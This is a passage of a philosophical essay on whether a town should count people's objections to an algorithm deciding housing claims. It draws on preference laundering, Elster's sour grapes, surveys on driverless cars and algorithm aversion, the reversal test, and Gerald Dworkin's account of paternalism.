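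Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences doesn't include ordinary self-interest, so the filter doesn't remove the preferences of people who simply hope to benefit from a human's bias. Most participants in the second experiment by Claudy and colleagues chose an openly biased human when the bias favoured them, but they could do so without wishing anyone harm. Such preferences may still cancel out when everyone's are added up, as the gains and losses from favouritism did in the earlier example of the 50 flats.

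A system of rights is the more familiar protection against nasty preferences. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, calls this an output filter, because it rules out certain decisions however many people want them. Laundering is an input filter, which excludes certain preferences before they are counted. Goodin thinks rights come too late, because an institution can disrespect people through its attitudes and motives as well as its actions. An institution that gives weight to contempt for some of its citizens has already insulted them, even if a right later prevents it from acting on the result.

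An output filter also lets hostile preferences influence the choice among the remaining options. Suppose the town may not use any algorithm that takes nationality into account. Residents who dislike foreigners could still tip the choice between two lawful algorithms towards the one that happens to refuse more foreigners. An input filter would remove their dislike from that choice as well.

Goodin's concern for dignity also applies to the forty claimants whose objection the town removes. They have done nothing shameful, and the town would treat them badly if it dropped their objection without telling them and explaining why.

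### Objecting on someone else's behalf

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude external preferences, a category much broader than malice. As Chang explains, these are preferences about what other people get, whereas personal preferences are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities. In an example from Sen and Williams, Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. The greater strength of his wish about her reading doesn't make it morally more important than his wish about his own. A single policy can satisfy both sorts of preference. A white applicant might support a law school that excludes black students because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one.

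Dworkin calls including external preferences "double counting". He means that a person's chance of getting what she wants would depend on how much other people respect or like her, as well as on what they want for themselves. This differs from the complaint about counting the algorithm's mistakes twice. H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving external preferences out is undercounting, which denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang thinks the phrase begs the question, since including these preferences only seems like double counting to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later wrote that he had meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it.

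Dworkin argues that utilitarians can't consistently give equal weight to everyone's preferences and stay neutral towards a Nazi's wish that some people's preferences should count for less. Chang denies that this is strictly a contradiction, because someone can believe a political view is false and still count the wishes of those who hold it. But anyone who did so would be partly conducting an opinion poll, and would make some people's own lives worse to satisfy opinions they consider false. Chang therefore excludes such preferences for a different reason. The ideal behind utilitarianism, as Chang understands it, is equal concern for everyone, and preferences that favour some people over others conflict with that ideal even when they aren't based on a political theory.

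The exclusion could decide the result in the town. Suppose the council also polls 1,000 residents who will never claim housing, and 300 of them object by 1 unit each to a machine judging the claimants. Counting these objections would reduce the total after the information filter from 180 to −120, and the officers would stay. Excluding them seems right, because only the claimants have to go through the procedure.

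A claimant's objection to a machine judging her own claim would therefore still count, but not her objection to it judging her neighbour's. If 2 of the 6 units that each of the twenty objectors reported concerned other people's claims, their counted objections would fall from 120 units to 80, and the total would rise to 220.

Whether to count a claimant's objection about her own case is less clear when the objection has a moral basis. Dworkin suggested excluding even personal preferences that depend on moral or political views, but Chang thinks this goes too far. If environmentalists get satisfaction from recycling because of their convictions, a planner who ignored that satisfaction would have a reason to discourage them from recycling. Chang would let people's moral views shape what they want for themselves, but wouldn't let them impose those views on others. By the same reasoning, if a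 claimant wants an officer to decide her own claim because she believes machines should not judge people, her preference would count.

The external filter has some harsh results. It would exclude a mother's wish that a person should hear her disabled son's claim, because Dworkin treats affection for particular people as external too. Harsanyi originally counted concern for family and friends, but later endorsed the exclusion of all external preferences. Excluding the mother's wish is easier to defend if her son can state his own preference, since that is already counted. If he is too ill to answer a questionnaire, his mother may be the best source on what he wants, and the town should use her answer as evidence of his preference.

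The distinction also weakens some of the evidence for a principled objection. Friis and Riley's participants rated whether jobs such as hearing officer should be off limits to machines, but probably few of them had a hearing of their own coming up. Many of their answers were probably about how society should treat people in general, and Dworkin wouldn't count those. The survey of British benefit claimants is more useful here because it included people whose own claims were at stake.

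What the town learns also depends on how it asks. Goodin observes that people often launder their own preferences when they make decisions together. Anthropologists found that Thai villagers voted at meetings on public works differently from how they had said they would, because community values became more important to them as they discussed the plans. Goodin welcomes this, but it is almost the opposite of Dworkin's filter. At a public meeting about the algorithm, people would tend to talk about what is right for everyone and hold back what they want for themselves. A claimant who just wants to speak to someone might say nothing, so the town would do better to ask her in private.

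### Whether there is a true preference to find

Laundering assumes that a corrected preference exists. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) challenge this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Economists traditionally supposed that people have stable preferences that don't depend on context, but behavioural research has cast doubt on that. A common response is to treat departures from standard rational choice theory as mistakes, and to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and his colleagues argue that this response implicitly relies on a model of a human being as an inner rational agent trapped in an outer psychological shell, which they consider implausible both as psychology and as philosophy. After the philosopher Daniel Hausman wrote a critical comment, they replied in *'On the Econ within'* (2016)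 that his position implicitly relies on an inner rational agent too.

Their criticism is a serious problem for the parts of Harsanyi's test that concern perfect reasoning and an ideal state of mind. Some people would rather use a forecaster who is occasionally exactly right than one who always misses by a little. It isn't clear what they would prefer after reasoning as carefully as possible, and perhaps no fact about them determines the answer. Even Vallentyne, who relies on cleaned-up preferences, acknowledges in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare* (1991) that there may be no fact about which of several versions of those preferences is the right one.

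The correction in the town requires much less. Forty claimants hold a belief about error rates that the town can disprove from its records. To remove m from c, the town has to find out how much of each objection concerns errors. That may be difficult in practice, but it doesn't require anyone to be perfectly rational underneath or to have stable preferences about everything.

When people's answers shift with the context and no false belief explains the shift, the town has no corrected figure to use and should work with a range. If the twenty reported an objection of 4 units each on one questionnaire and 8 on another, the total would be between 140 and 220, and the algorithm would be the better option either way. If the range included zero, the town would have to admit that it didn't know which option was better.

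### Whose values choose the filter

A more political worry is that whoever aggregates preferences could choose a filter to get the answer they want. Goodin tries to prevent this by basing the case for laundering on people's own preferences. For example, people may choose badly because they lack information, or they may agree to stop meddling in each other's lives if everyone else does the same. People may also have preferences about their own preferences. A claimant who wishes she didn't dislike machines would hardly complain if the town ignored that dislike.

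Goodin also allows an aggregator to override a stated preference because of an implicit one that the person doesn't acknowledge. His example, from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, is a driver who fully understands the risks but won't wear a seat belt. The argument is that the driver's refusal must be inconsistent with something else he wants, given his plans and commitments.

An official could use the same argument against any of the twenty claimants. He could say that a claimant has applied for a flat, so getting a flat must be her deeper aim, and her wish for an officer gets in the way. But she may want both the flat and the hearing, and may consistently accept a slightly higher risk of a wrong decision in order to be heard. The official has attributed to her his own view that accuracy matters more than being heard. Goodin accepts that grounds internal to people's preferences may justify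 only some laundering, and that anyone who wants to launder preferences more thoroughly will have to appeal to ideals instead.

Even a technical-looking condition can change the total. Adler suggests that a preference is relevant to someone's well-being only if she would have it if she were rational, well informed and self-interested. A claimant who wants an officer in order to be heard meets the self-interest condition. A claimant who expects no benefit to herself and wants an officer only because she thinks it is wrong for machines to judge people may not meet it, although Chang would count her wish about her own claim. If ten of the twenty were like the second claimant, Adler's condition would raise the total from 180 to 240.

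Fanciullo gives a reason for taking Adler's side. In an example he borrows from Hausman, Jill drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. She prefers water in the sense that she chooses it, but she prefers wine in the sense that she is more attracted to it. Fanciullo argues that the first sense of "preference" is closely connected only with choice, and the second only with welfare. A claimant who refuses the algorithm purely out of duty may be like Jill, and wouldn't necessarily be worse off if the algorithm decided. But many people who think a practice is wrong also hate being subjected to it, and it does make them worse off.

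Counting every preference as stated isn't neutral either, because it lets false beliefs about error rates determine how a town assesses everyone's claim. The town can limit the influence of its own values by correcting only beliefs it can disprove from its records, and by settling the rules before it knows the totals. It must also correct supporters' mistakes, as the fraud algorithm example showed. Someone might still call this paternalistic, though Goodin points out that disregarding a demand is milder than forcing a person to act against her will.

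### When informed people still disagree

People with perfect information might still disagree. Adler considers theories on which moral facts depend on the preferences of ideal advisors, who are well informed, rational and impartial. Some philosophers seem to expect that all such advisors would rank the options the same way. Adler asks what would follow if they didn't.

Suppose there are at least three options and the advisors might rank them in any way. Adler requires that any method of combining their rankings treat all the advisors alike, follow them when they all agree, and compare any two options using only the advisors' rankings of those two. Only the Unanimity Rule meets these conditions and one more of the same sort. It ranks one option above another only if all the advisors do, and leaves the two unranked relative to each other when the advisors disagree.

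Suppose three ideal advisors compare the officers, the algorithm alone, and the algorithm with a personal hearing before any refusal. All three think the algorithm is better with a hearing than without one. Two rank the officers last, and the third ranks them first. The Unanimity Rule then supports adding the hearing, but it doesn't rank the officers above or below the algorithm.

This doesn't undermine the total of 180. The advisors are expressing moral views about which option is best, whereas the town is adding up gains and losses measured in common units, so it can reach a verdict even though eighty claimants gain and twenty lose. But informed and impartial people might well disagree about whether the twenty claimants' objection should count as a loss, and better data on the algorithm's accuracy wouldn't settle that disagreement.

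### The welfare that a filter leaves out

Satisfying an excluded preference can still make the person happier. Vallentyne thinks an aggregator should neither take such welfare at face value nor ignore it. In his example, Robert can play Maria either disco, which she likes, or opera, which she dislikes. He likes both equally, but he also enjoys making her listen to music she dislikes. Vallentyne compares their "reconstructed" welfare, which leaves out suspect sources such as Robert's malice, with their full welfare.

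| Option | Reconstructed welfare (Robert + Maria) | Full welfare (Robert + Maria) |
|---|---|---|
| Disco | 60 + 60 = 120 | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Opera | 60 + 0 = 60 | 120 + 0 = 120 |
| Opera, if Maria also wants Robert to hear it | 60 + 0 = 60 | 120 + 70 = 190 |

If we judged by full welfare, opera would be as good as disco, although its only advantage is Robert's pleasure in Maria's discomfort. This is a reason not to count the excluded welfare in full. In the last row, Maria has a meddlesome wish of her own, that Robert should listen to opera, and satisfying it more than makes up for having to hear the music herself. Reconstructed welfare still favours disco, so ignoring the excluded welfare would leave both of them worse off than they would be with opera, and nobody would benefit.

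Vallentyne's solution starts with the options that are best by reconstructed welfare. He then rules out any option that would leave someone's full welfare lower than it would be under every one of those best options. From what remains, he chooses the option with the most full welfare. This rules out opera when Maria simply dislikes it, and requires opera when both people would be better off with it.

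The method gives external preferences a modest role in the town's decision. If the claimants would be equally well off with the officers or the algorithm, the town could let the other residents' preference for officers break the tie.

Vallentyne's method is less suitable for distress. Suppose 99 claimants would be so frightened of the algorithm that they would be better off with the officers, but the town left their fear out of reconstructed welfare because it rested on a false belief. The algorithm would then be the best option by that measure. One remaining claimant who didn't mind the algorithm would lose 3 units if the officers stayed, and that loss would be enough to rule the officers out. Vallentyne recognises that his method can seem implausible when it denies large benefits to many people. In Robert's case there is a good reason to be strict, because his extra pleasure depends on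 Maria's discomfort. The frightened claimants aren't trying to make anyone else worse off, so their distress should be counted in the ordinary sum.

### What remains after filtering

The information filter removes performance objections that rest on false beliefs. It gives the town no reason to remove principled objections, because the people who hold them may already know exactly how accurate the algorithm is. The moral filter rarely applies to algorithm aversion, and the external filter, as Chang revises it, removes only the part of an objection that concerns other people's cases. A claimant's informed wish for a person to decide her own claim passes all three filters. To exclude that wish, the town would need another argument, such as Adler's condition of self-interest, which it would have to defend as a view about welfare.

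Harsanyi's own theory has room for a value of this kind. He thought it too strict to require people always to do whatever is most useful to society, so he gave some weight to the freedom to choose. Let W\* be the social value of the best available activity, W\*\* the value of a less useful one, and V the value of having a free choice between them. The less useful activity is permissible if

W\*\* + V ≥ W\*

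Suppose that helping a charity this evening would be worth 10 units and reading a novel 8. If free choice is worth 3, reading the novel is permissible, because 8 + 3 is more than 10. Harsanyi was thinking of how people spend their own time and didn't discuss who should decide housing claims. But he evidently thought that free choice would still count, along with outcomes, after people's mistakes were corrected.

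The algorithm comes out ahead in the town because only twenty claimants object to it on principle. At 6 units each, fifty such objections would cancel the 300-unit gain in accuracy, and fifty-five would bring the total to 300 − 330 = −30. The town would then have a good reason to keep the officers even if it had corrected every mistaken belief about the algorithm.

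## What it shows when people get used to algorithms

Fifty-five principled objections would be enough to keep the officers. But the town might expect the objectors to mind the algorithm less after living with it for a while, and then the total would change. Before relying on that forecast, the town needs to know whether people do get used to algorithms, and whether getting used to one shows that they were wrong to object.

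### Two decades of experiments

Meike Zehnle, Christian Hildebrand and Ana Valenzuela pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants for *Not all AI is created equal*. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans, with a Cohen's d of −0.21. This statistic expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare studies that used different scales:

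d = (average response to AI − average response to a human) / standard deviation

If answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, a d of −0.21 would be a difference of about 0.3 points. Results varied widely around this average. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the output of the researchers' analysis, the prediction interval for a new result runs from −1.20 to 0.78. Aversion was stronger when the AI had extensive autonomy (−0.28) than when it had little (−0.05). It was also fairly strong in social welfare (−0.40), the area closest to the town's decision, although only 15 results came from that area.

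Aversion has weakened over time. The average was −0.42 in 2015–2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards, with the latest studies dating from 2023. The output also separates cognitive responses, such as judgements of competence, from feelings and behaviour:

| Period | Cognitive | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
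| 2020 onwards | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

The early figures are unreliable because only 14 of the 440 results date from before 2010. In the latest period, people thought AI was about as competent as humans but still liked it less and were less inclined to use it. This is roughly what we would expect if objections to AI's performance were disappearing and some other objections were not.

But the trend comes from different people judging different machines, and the machines got better. Someone who distrusted a translation program in 2008 and trusts one now wasn't necessarily wrong in 2008.

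Zehnle and her colleagues argue that research methods often create the resistance, and they cite smaller effects in more realistic studies as evidence. Their results support this only weakly when the features of a realistic study are taken one at a time. Aversion was −0.16 when participants had something at stake and −0.22 when they didn't, and −0.14 when researchers measured behaviour and −0.23 when they measured something else. Chance could explain both differences. Field studies found slightly more aversion than other studies, though they supplied only 21 results. Study design made a clearer difference. Aversion was −0.38 when the same people judged both the AI and the human, twice the −0.19 found when separate groups judged them.

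### What repetition teaches

Experiments that follow the same people over time are better evidence of what experience does. In the first aversion experiments, seeing the model make mistakes put people off it. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience*, gave participants longer to compare the algorithm with themselves. In each of 40 rounds, participants predicted whether a share price would rise or fall, and they could use an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Their own hunches usually did significantly worse. They had a financial incentive to do well and got feedback after every round. They overestimated their own ability at first, but over time they judged it more accurately and used the algorithm more often.

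*The adoption of algorithmic decision-making agents over time* (Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider, 2022) reported a similar change. Its 474 online participants earned money by predicting which crowdfunding projects would reach their targets. In each of seven rounds, they looked at three projects and either decided for themselves or handed the decision to an AI system. Low costs and hearing that other people had used the system successfully both made participants more willing to try it. These differences shrank as the rounds went on and more people used the system. Freisinger and her colleagues conclude that aversion seems to be temporary, but the whole study took participants less than 15 minutes on average.

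Participants in both experiments could always rely on their own judgement, so they turned to the algorithm by choice. But they were trying to make money, and they could use the feedback to make more. A claimant who wants a person to hear her case would learn little from 40 rounds of accuracy figures.

### People who have ridden in a driverless car

Driverless taxis provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Among those who had ridden in a driverless car, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, a survey of 8,567 adults from the same winter, also found that having ridden in one was the best predictor of comfort.

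These gaps don't show that anyone changed their mind. In Pew's survey, comfortable riders made up about 2% of all adults (40% of the 5% who had taken a ride), while 7% of all adults were comfortable. If people who already liked the idea were the first to book a ride, that alone could explain the whole gap.

Cox Automotive, a car industry company, asked riders about the change directly, and 83% said their view of autonomous vehicles had improved after a ride, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). This is better evidence of a change, but it relies on people remembering what they used to think. Cox's sample may also be unusual. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 18% of respondents had used a robotaxi, more than three times the share Pew found. A survey that questioned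 the same people before and after their first ride would be more convincing than any of these.

People in San Francisco share the streets with driverless cars whether or not they ride in them, so a poll of residents is less skewed by who chose to try one than a poll of riders would be. In a poll of 1,077 registered voters there, 42% called the cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. This suggests that people can live with the cars without much hostility, but a single poll can't show how much opinion has changed.

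Exposure may also make people more selective about which algorithms they accept. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* describes a survey of three Texan cities by the campaign group SAVE-US. In Austin, 36% considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Yet Austin was also the most opposed to Tesla's Robotaxi service, with 73% saying it should not operate. If people there were just getting numb to driverless cars, they would presumably have minded all of them less. SAVE-US criticises Tesla's crash record, so its questions may have encouraged opposition, but that wouldn't explain why Austin differed from the other cities.

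### Attitudes that have not softened

InsideEVs reports that in a 2025 survey by the motoring association AAA, the share of respondents who trusted self-driving cars rose from 9% to 13% in a year, while enthusiasm for developing them further fell from 18% to 13%. Pavlov's *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* describes a survey by the research company J.D. Power in which 58% of Americans correctly defined full automation, up from 43% two years earlier, but their confidence in it hadn't changed.

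More knowledge can give people new objections. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an analysis of answers from 4,631 Americans. Those who knew more about driverless vehicles were more willing to ride in one, but also more likely to think that the technology could disrupt jobs and worsen inequality. In Britain, where robotaxis have only just arrived, more than 60% expect driverless vehicles to harm employment, according to Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. Passengers can learn from a smooth ride that the car drives well, but not what will happen to taxi drivers.

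Some people would apparently refuse robotaxis whatever their safety record. In a survey cited by CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem*, 42% of Americans remained opposed even when assured that robotaxis were 100% safe. Some of them probably didn't believe the assurance. But moral opposition to AI can last. Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues contacted people again after 573 days and found them still acting on theirs.

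### Three ways to stop minding

People who expect resistance to fade often mention lifts. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant quoted in Mass Transit, says that people "used to be very scared of elevators", which once had drivers too. His remark isn't a historical record of what passengers felt, and even if it is accurate, it doesn't explain why they stopped being afraid. They may have learned that lifts were safe without an operator. But passengers who liked having an operator may have stopped thinking about it, or accepted that no building would employ one for their sake.

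The same three things could happen in the town. Suppose Ana, Beth and Carla each objected to the algorithm by 6 units, and after two years of compulsory use each reports an objection of only 1 unit.

Ana wanted to explain her situation to a person. She has since learned that she was mistaken about what she needed, because the written statement she gives the algorithm lets her say more than a hurried interview did, and her case gets more attention as a result.

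Beth wanted a person to tell her the decision. Nobody does now, and she has stopped thinking about it. She is better off without the distress, but she hasn't learned anything that shows her original wish was mistaken, just as people who stop noticing traffic noise haven't learned that quiet is worthless.

Carla would still rather see an officer, but the office has closed its counter and she sees no point in minding something she can't change. She therefore gives a low number, even though she may be losing as much as ever.

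Only Ana's change of mind shows an earlier error. A survey would record the same 1 unit for all three.

### Sour grapes

Carla might go further and persuade herself that she never wanted an officer. The philosopher Jon Elster analyses this kind of change in his essay *Sour grapes*, in the collection edited by Sen and Williams. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Judged by his preferences, he loses nothing if we keep the grapes from him. But he has those preferences only because he can't have the grapes, so they don't do much to justify keeping the grapes from him.

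Elster calls such preferences adaptive. Wanting what one can't have is unpleasant, and the mind relieves the tension by changing the want. Elster stresses that this happens without the person noticing. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, may by contrast remain fully in charge of her wants. She also usually learns to appreciate what she has, whereas someone with sour grapes usually belittles what she has lost, often more than necessary.

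The town could use that difference. If claimants begin to remember the officers as rude and lazy after two years without contact, and nothing new has come to light, the town should suspect sour grapes. It would be more reassuring if claimants praised particular features of the algorithm.

Elster distinguishes learning from adaptation mainly by whether the change reverses. He discusses a farm labourer who doesn't want to move to the city but is glad to be there once he has moved. Going back to the farm will restore his old opinion if he has merely adapted, but won't by itself do so if he has learned what city life is like. If he has merely adapted, he would also have adapted just as well to staying. The test isn't perfect, because addiction can also be hard to reverse, and a person who has learned something may change her mind again when she learns more.

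He adds that if someone wants to do a thing, and knows that she is free to do it and free not to, necessity can't have shaped her want. A claimant who uses the algorithm while an officer is available at the next desk meets this condition, but no one can meet it if use is compulsory.

### Would they go back?

The town would therefore learn most by offering claimants the officers again and seeing who goes back to them. It could also ask claimants why they changed their views, and remind them what the old procedure involved before asking how much they mind the new one.

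| What the town does | Ana | Beth | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers an officer again | Stays with the algorithm | May stay out of habit | Returns to the officer |
| Asks what changed her mind | Names something she found out | Can't name anything | Says that objecting was pointless |
| Reminds her of the old procedure | Still doesn't mind | May start to mind again | Admits that she always minded |

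These are expectations, and real people's choices would be less tidy. The offer also has to be fair. After ten years without claimants, the officers may be slow and out of practice, and Carla might stay with the algorithm for that reason. If returning means filling in a long form, she may not bother. The town would learn most if claimants could easily return to officers as good as the ones they lost.

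Elster similarly suggests a general policy of letting people try new arrangements without committing to them, so that their preferences reflect experience of both the old and the new. The town could run the algorithm for two years while keeping enough officers to take over the claims again.

### The reversal test

The original objection could also be just attachment to the familiar. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect this status quo bias. When someone believes that increasing some quantity would make things worse, the test is to ask whether reducing it would also make things worse. If she says yes, she is claiming that the present level is about the best one, and she should be able to explain why. If she can't, she may well be biased towards the status quo.

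Suppose computers already decide the simplest fifth of housing claims in another town, and claimants oppose raising that to three-fifths. The council could ask whether they would rather have computers decide none. Those who say yes aren't attached to the status quo, since they want to change it. Those who say no have to explain why a fifth is better than more or less. They could reasonably say that the simple claims only require arithmetic, but it wouldn't be enough to say that the town already does it this way.

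The test doesn't help in the original town, where officers decide every claim and the machine's share can't be reduced any further. Elsewhere, someone might reasonably oppose any change because change is expensive and confusing. Passing the test also doesn't make an objection a good one, because a person with an unreasonable hatred of computers would pass it by wanting to remove them all.

The test also applies to people who have got used to the algorithm. If claimants oppose replacing the officers with the algorithm, and ten years later oppose bringing the officers back, status quo bias could explain either objection. An official who dismisses the first objection as status quo bias can't fairly treat the second as proof that the algorithm was a success.

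### Today's preferences or tomorrow's

Even when claimants change their minds without mistake or pressure, the town has to decide whether to judge the later years by what they want now or by what they will want then. Voorhoeve argues in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that neither answer is satisfactory.

His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker. Paul cares about what sort of person he is, so he can rate lives in which he has different values. He rates his present life 0.8 on a scale from 0 (the worst life) to 1 (the best). He rates life as a successful banker with a banker's values only 0.3, because he would hate to stop caring about art. But if he did become that banker, he would rate that life 1.

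If we judge each life by the values Paul would have while living it, his welfare rises from 0.8 to 1, but this ignores his present interest in keeping his own values. If we judge both lives by his present values, his welfare falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and we continue to count a contented banker as badly off by standards he no longer accepts. Voorhoeve also considers averaging the two sets of values according to how long Paul holds each, but thinks this combines the faults of both. It could imply that evening classes in art appreciation would benefit a banker who saw no value in them, just because he had spent 30 years as an artist.

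Not every change of taste raises this difficulty. Someone who cares only about pleasure may switch from liking fish to liking steak, but she can judge both dinners by the pleasure they give her. Beth may be like this. If all she ever wanted was to avoid discomfort, she is better off now that it has gone, and the town should count her objection only as strongly as she now feels it. But another claimant might have been appalled at the idea of becoming someone who didn't mind a machine judging her. Her indifference after two years is what she wanted to avoid, so she is in Paul's position.

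Carla's case is easier. Voorhoeve allows that coercion, or an environment that limits people too much, may discredit the view someone holds after a change. Closing the only counter where she could see an officer seems to limit her in that way, at least if the town had no good reason to close it.

Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with very different values can recognise as important, such as health, leisure and success in one's main endeavours. The town could then ask whether a hearing from another person belongs on the list, instead of asking how much each claimant currently misses it. That would protect claimants who had given up, but it would also count the loss of a hearing against the algorithm even for claimants like Ana, who are happier without one.

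### Ten years of compulsory use

Suppose the town makes the algorithm compulsory for ten years, and the same 100 people have a claim every year. The town has already corrected the forty claimants' false belief about errors, so only the principled objections remain. The gain in accuracy is 300 units a year, or 3,000 in all. Each objector loses 6 units a year for the first two years, then reports a loss of 1 unit a year for the remaining eight.

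If the town counts the objection as it fades, each objector loses (2 × 6) + (8 × 1) = 20 units over the decade. If the town counts it at its original strength throughout, each loses 10 × 6 = 60.

| Strength counted | 20 objectors | 55 objectors | 100 objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it fades | 3,000 − 400 = 2,600 | 3,000 − 1,100 = 1,900 | 3,000 − 2,000 = 1,000 |
| Original strength throughout | 3,000 − 1,200 = 1,800 | 3,000 − 3,300 = −300 | 3,000 − 6,000 = −3,000 |

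With twenty objectors, the algorithm is the better choice under either way of counting, so the town doesn't need to settle the philosophical question. The town could also treat different objectors differently. If ten of the twenty were like Ana and ten like Carla, the two groups' losses would be 200 and 600 units, bringing the total to 2,200.

With fifty-five objectors, the choice of method decides the result. The last column, where every claimant in the town objects on principle, is more troubling. Together the claimants lose a net 300 units in each of the first two years. But if the town counts the objection as it fades, the gains in later years outweigh these losses, and the town can go ahead against the wishes of everyone affected. No number of objectors could stop it if they were going to get used to the algorithm this quickly.

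### Acceptance that the town produces itself

A forecast like that is dangerous in the hands of the institution that wants the algorithm, because the institution can help make it come true. The town could install the system, close the counter, wait two years and then survey the claimants. If it found that they barely minded, it could cite the result as proof that the original objections were groundless, and cite it again the next time it wanted to replace some officials.

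The town's officials might sincerely believe that they had won people over when the claimants had just stopped hoping for anything else. Elster doubts that rulers can usually make their subjects content on purpose. Contentment with little suits the rulers, but it arises because the subjects find constant frustration hard to bear.

Something like this could happen with driverless cars. Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming for Everyone Else* reports a Gallup poll in which 31% of Americans expected the cars to be in common use within five years, up from 19% in 2018. But only 19% thought they were likely to own or lease one in the next 20 years. Many of the others may prefer to hail one. But someone who doesn't want a technology and thinks it is coming anyway has a reason to stop objecting before she has learned anything about it.

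Elster argues that we can't judge an arrangement only by how satisfied people are with it now, because satisfaction that comes from resignation may look the same as satisfaction that comes from getting what one freely wants. We also need to know how the preference formed. The town should therefore record how strongly claimants object before it installs the algorithm, and say in advance what evidence would count as acceptance. Someone outside the department that runs the system should carry out the later survey. Above all, the town should keep a human alternative open while it collects the evidence, although whether to offer one permanently is a separate question.

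A council that kept the officers and never tried the algorithm would face the same problem. If it cited claimants' loyalty to the officers as a reason to change nothing, it would also be relying on a preference it helped create.

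## Whether overriding the reluctance is paternalistic

A town that installs an algorithm over its claimants' objections, without waiting for them to get used to it, will probably be accused of paternalism. Whether the accusation is fair depends on what the objectors know and whose good the town is trying to promote.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wanted to exclude external preferences) sets out three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Someone acts paternalistically towards another person if

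1. what she does interferes with his liberty or autonomy,
2. she does it without his consent, and
3. she does it only because she believes it will improve his welfare or otherwise promote his interests, values or good.

### Two patients and a driver

Three invented cases show how the conditions work. Nadia needs a diagnosis. She knows the hospital's algorithm misses 10% of tumours and its doctors miss 20%, but she still wants a doctor to diagnose her. The hospital will treat her only if the algorithm diagnoses her, and its only reason is her health.

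Ruth also refuses the algorithm, but only because she thinks it misses 30% of tumours. All she wants is the more accurate diagnosis.

Tom wants to drive himself to work. A new law allows only driverless cars on his road, because human drivers there kill more pedestrians.

| | Interferes with liberty or autonomy | Without consent | Only for the person's own good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital overrides Nadia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
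| The hospital overrides Ruth without explaining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The law stops Tom driving | Yes | Yes | No |

Dworkin counts imposing conditions as a clear interference, so Nadia can object even though nobody physically restrains her. Her complaint would be weaker if the hospital had never offered diagnoses by a doctor. Dworkin discusses a father who doubts that his daughter can handle money, and so leaves it to her sibling to use in her interests. The daughter had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that her father interfered with her liberty. Similarly, Nadia's case may depend on whether patients are entitled to a doctor.

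The hospital can defend overriding Nadia only by claiming that she is wrong about what matters. Dworkin calls this strong paternalism, and his example is forcing a motorcyclist to wear a helmet when he really prefers the wind in his hair to greater safety. The hospital may not make Nadia better off. If deciding how to be diagnosed is part of what is good for her, she loses something when the hospital decides, and the accuracy figures don't show whether she gains more than she loses.

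Ruth's mistake is about the facts, and the algorithm would serve her own aim. Weak paternalism allows interference in cases like hers, where the means a person has chosen are likely to defeat her ends. Soft paternalism allows less. In John Stuart Mill's example, as Dworkin tells it, a man who speaks only Japanese is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would stop him by force to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. Ruth speaks the same language as her doctors, so the hospital can tell her the figures instead of overriding her choice. If she still wants a doctor, her refusal is as informed as Nadia's, and a soft paternalist would respect it.

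The law that stops Tom driving is not paternalistic, because it protects other people. It could still be a bad law, for example if the death rates behind it were wrong. Lawmakers often have mixed motives, and here they may also want to protect Tom, who would probably be safer in a driverless car too. Dworkin wonders whether "only" in the third condition is too strong. One test is whether the law would still be justified if we ignored the drivers' own safety. Suppose a ban must save at least 10 lives a year to be justified. If it would save 12 pedestrians and 5 drivers who would have died through their own mistakes, saving the pedestrians is enough to justify it. If it would save 7 pedestrians and 5 such drivers, it reaches 10 only by protecting drivers from themselves, so it is partly paternalistic.

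Much of the dispute over algorithm aversion seems to come from treating these three people alike. Woods uses "robophobia" for cases on roads, in hospitals and in courts, although he accepts that different concerns motivate his examples. On the roads, refusing a safer machine can kill people who had no say in the decision, which is a strong reason to override the refusal. That reason doesn't apply to Nadia, who is mainly risking her own health. Opponents of automation make the reverse mistake if they cite a patient's right to refuse treatment to defend a right to drive.

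Among the housing claimants, the forty who have the error rates wrong are like Ruth. The twenty who object on principle know as much as Nadia does, and the town overrides them for the sake of the other eighty claimants, not for their own good. By the town's own figures, each of the twenty loses 3 units and each of the eighty gains 3. The twenty can complain that this is unfair, but the town doesn't claim to know their interests better than they do.

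### Discounting a preference without coercing anyone

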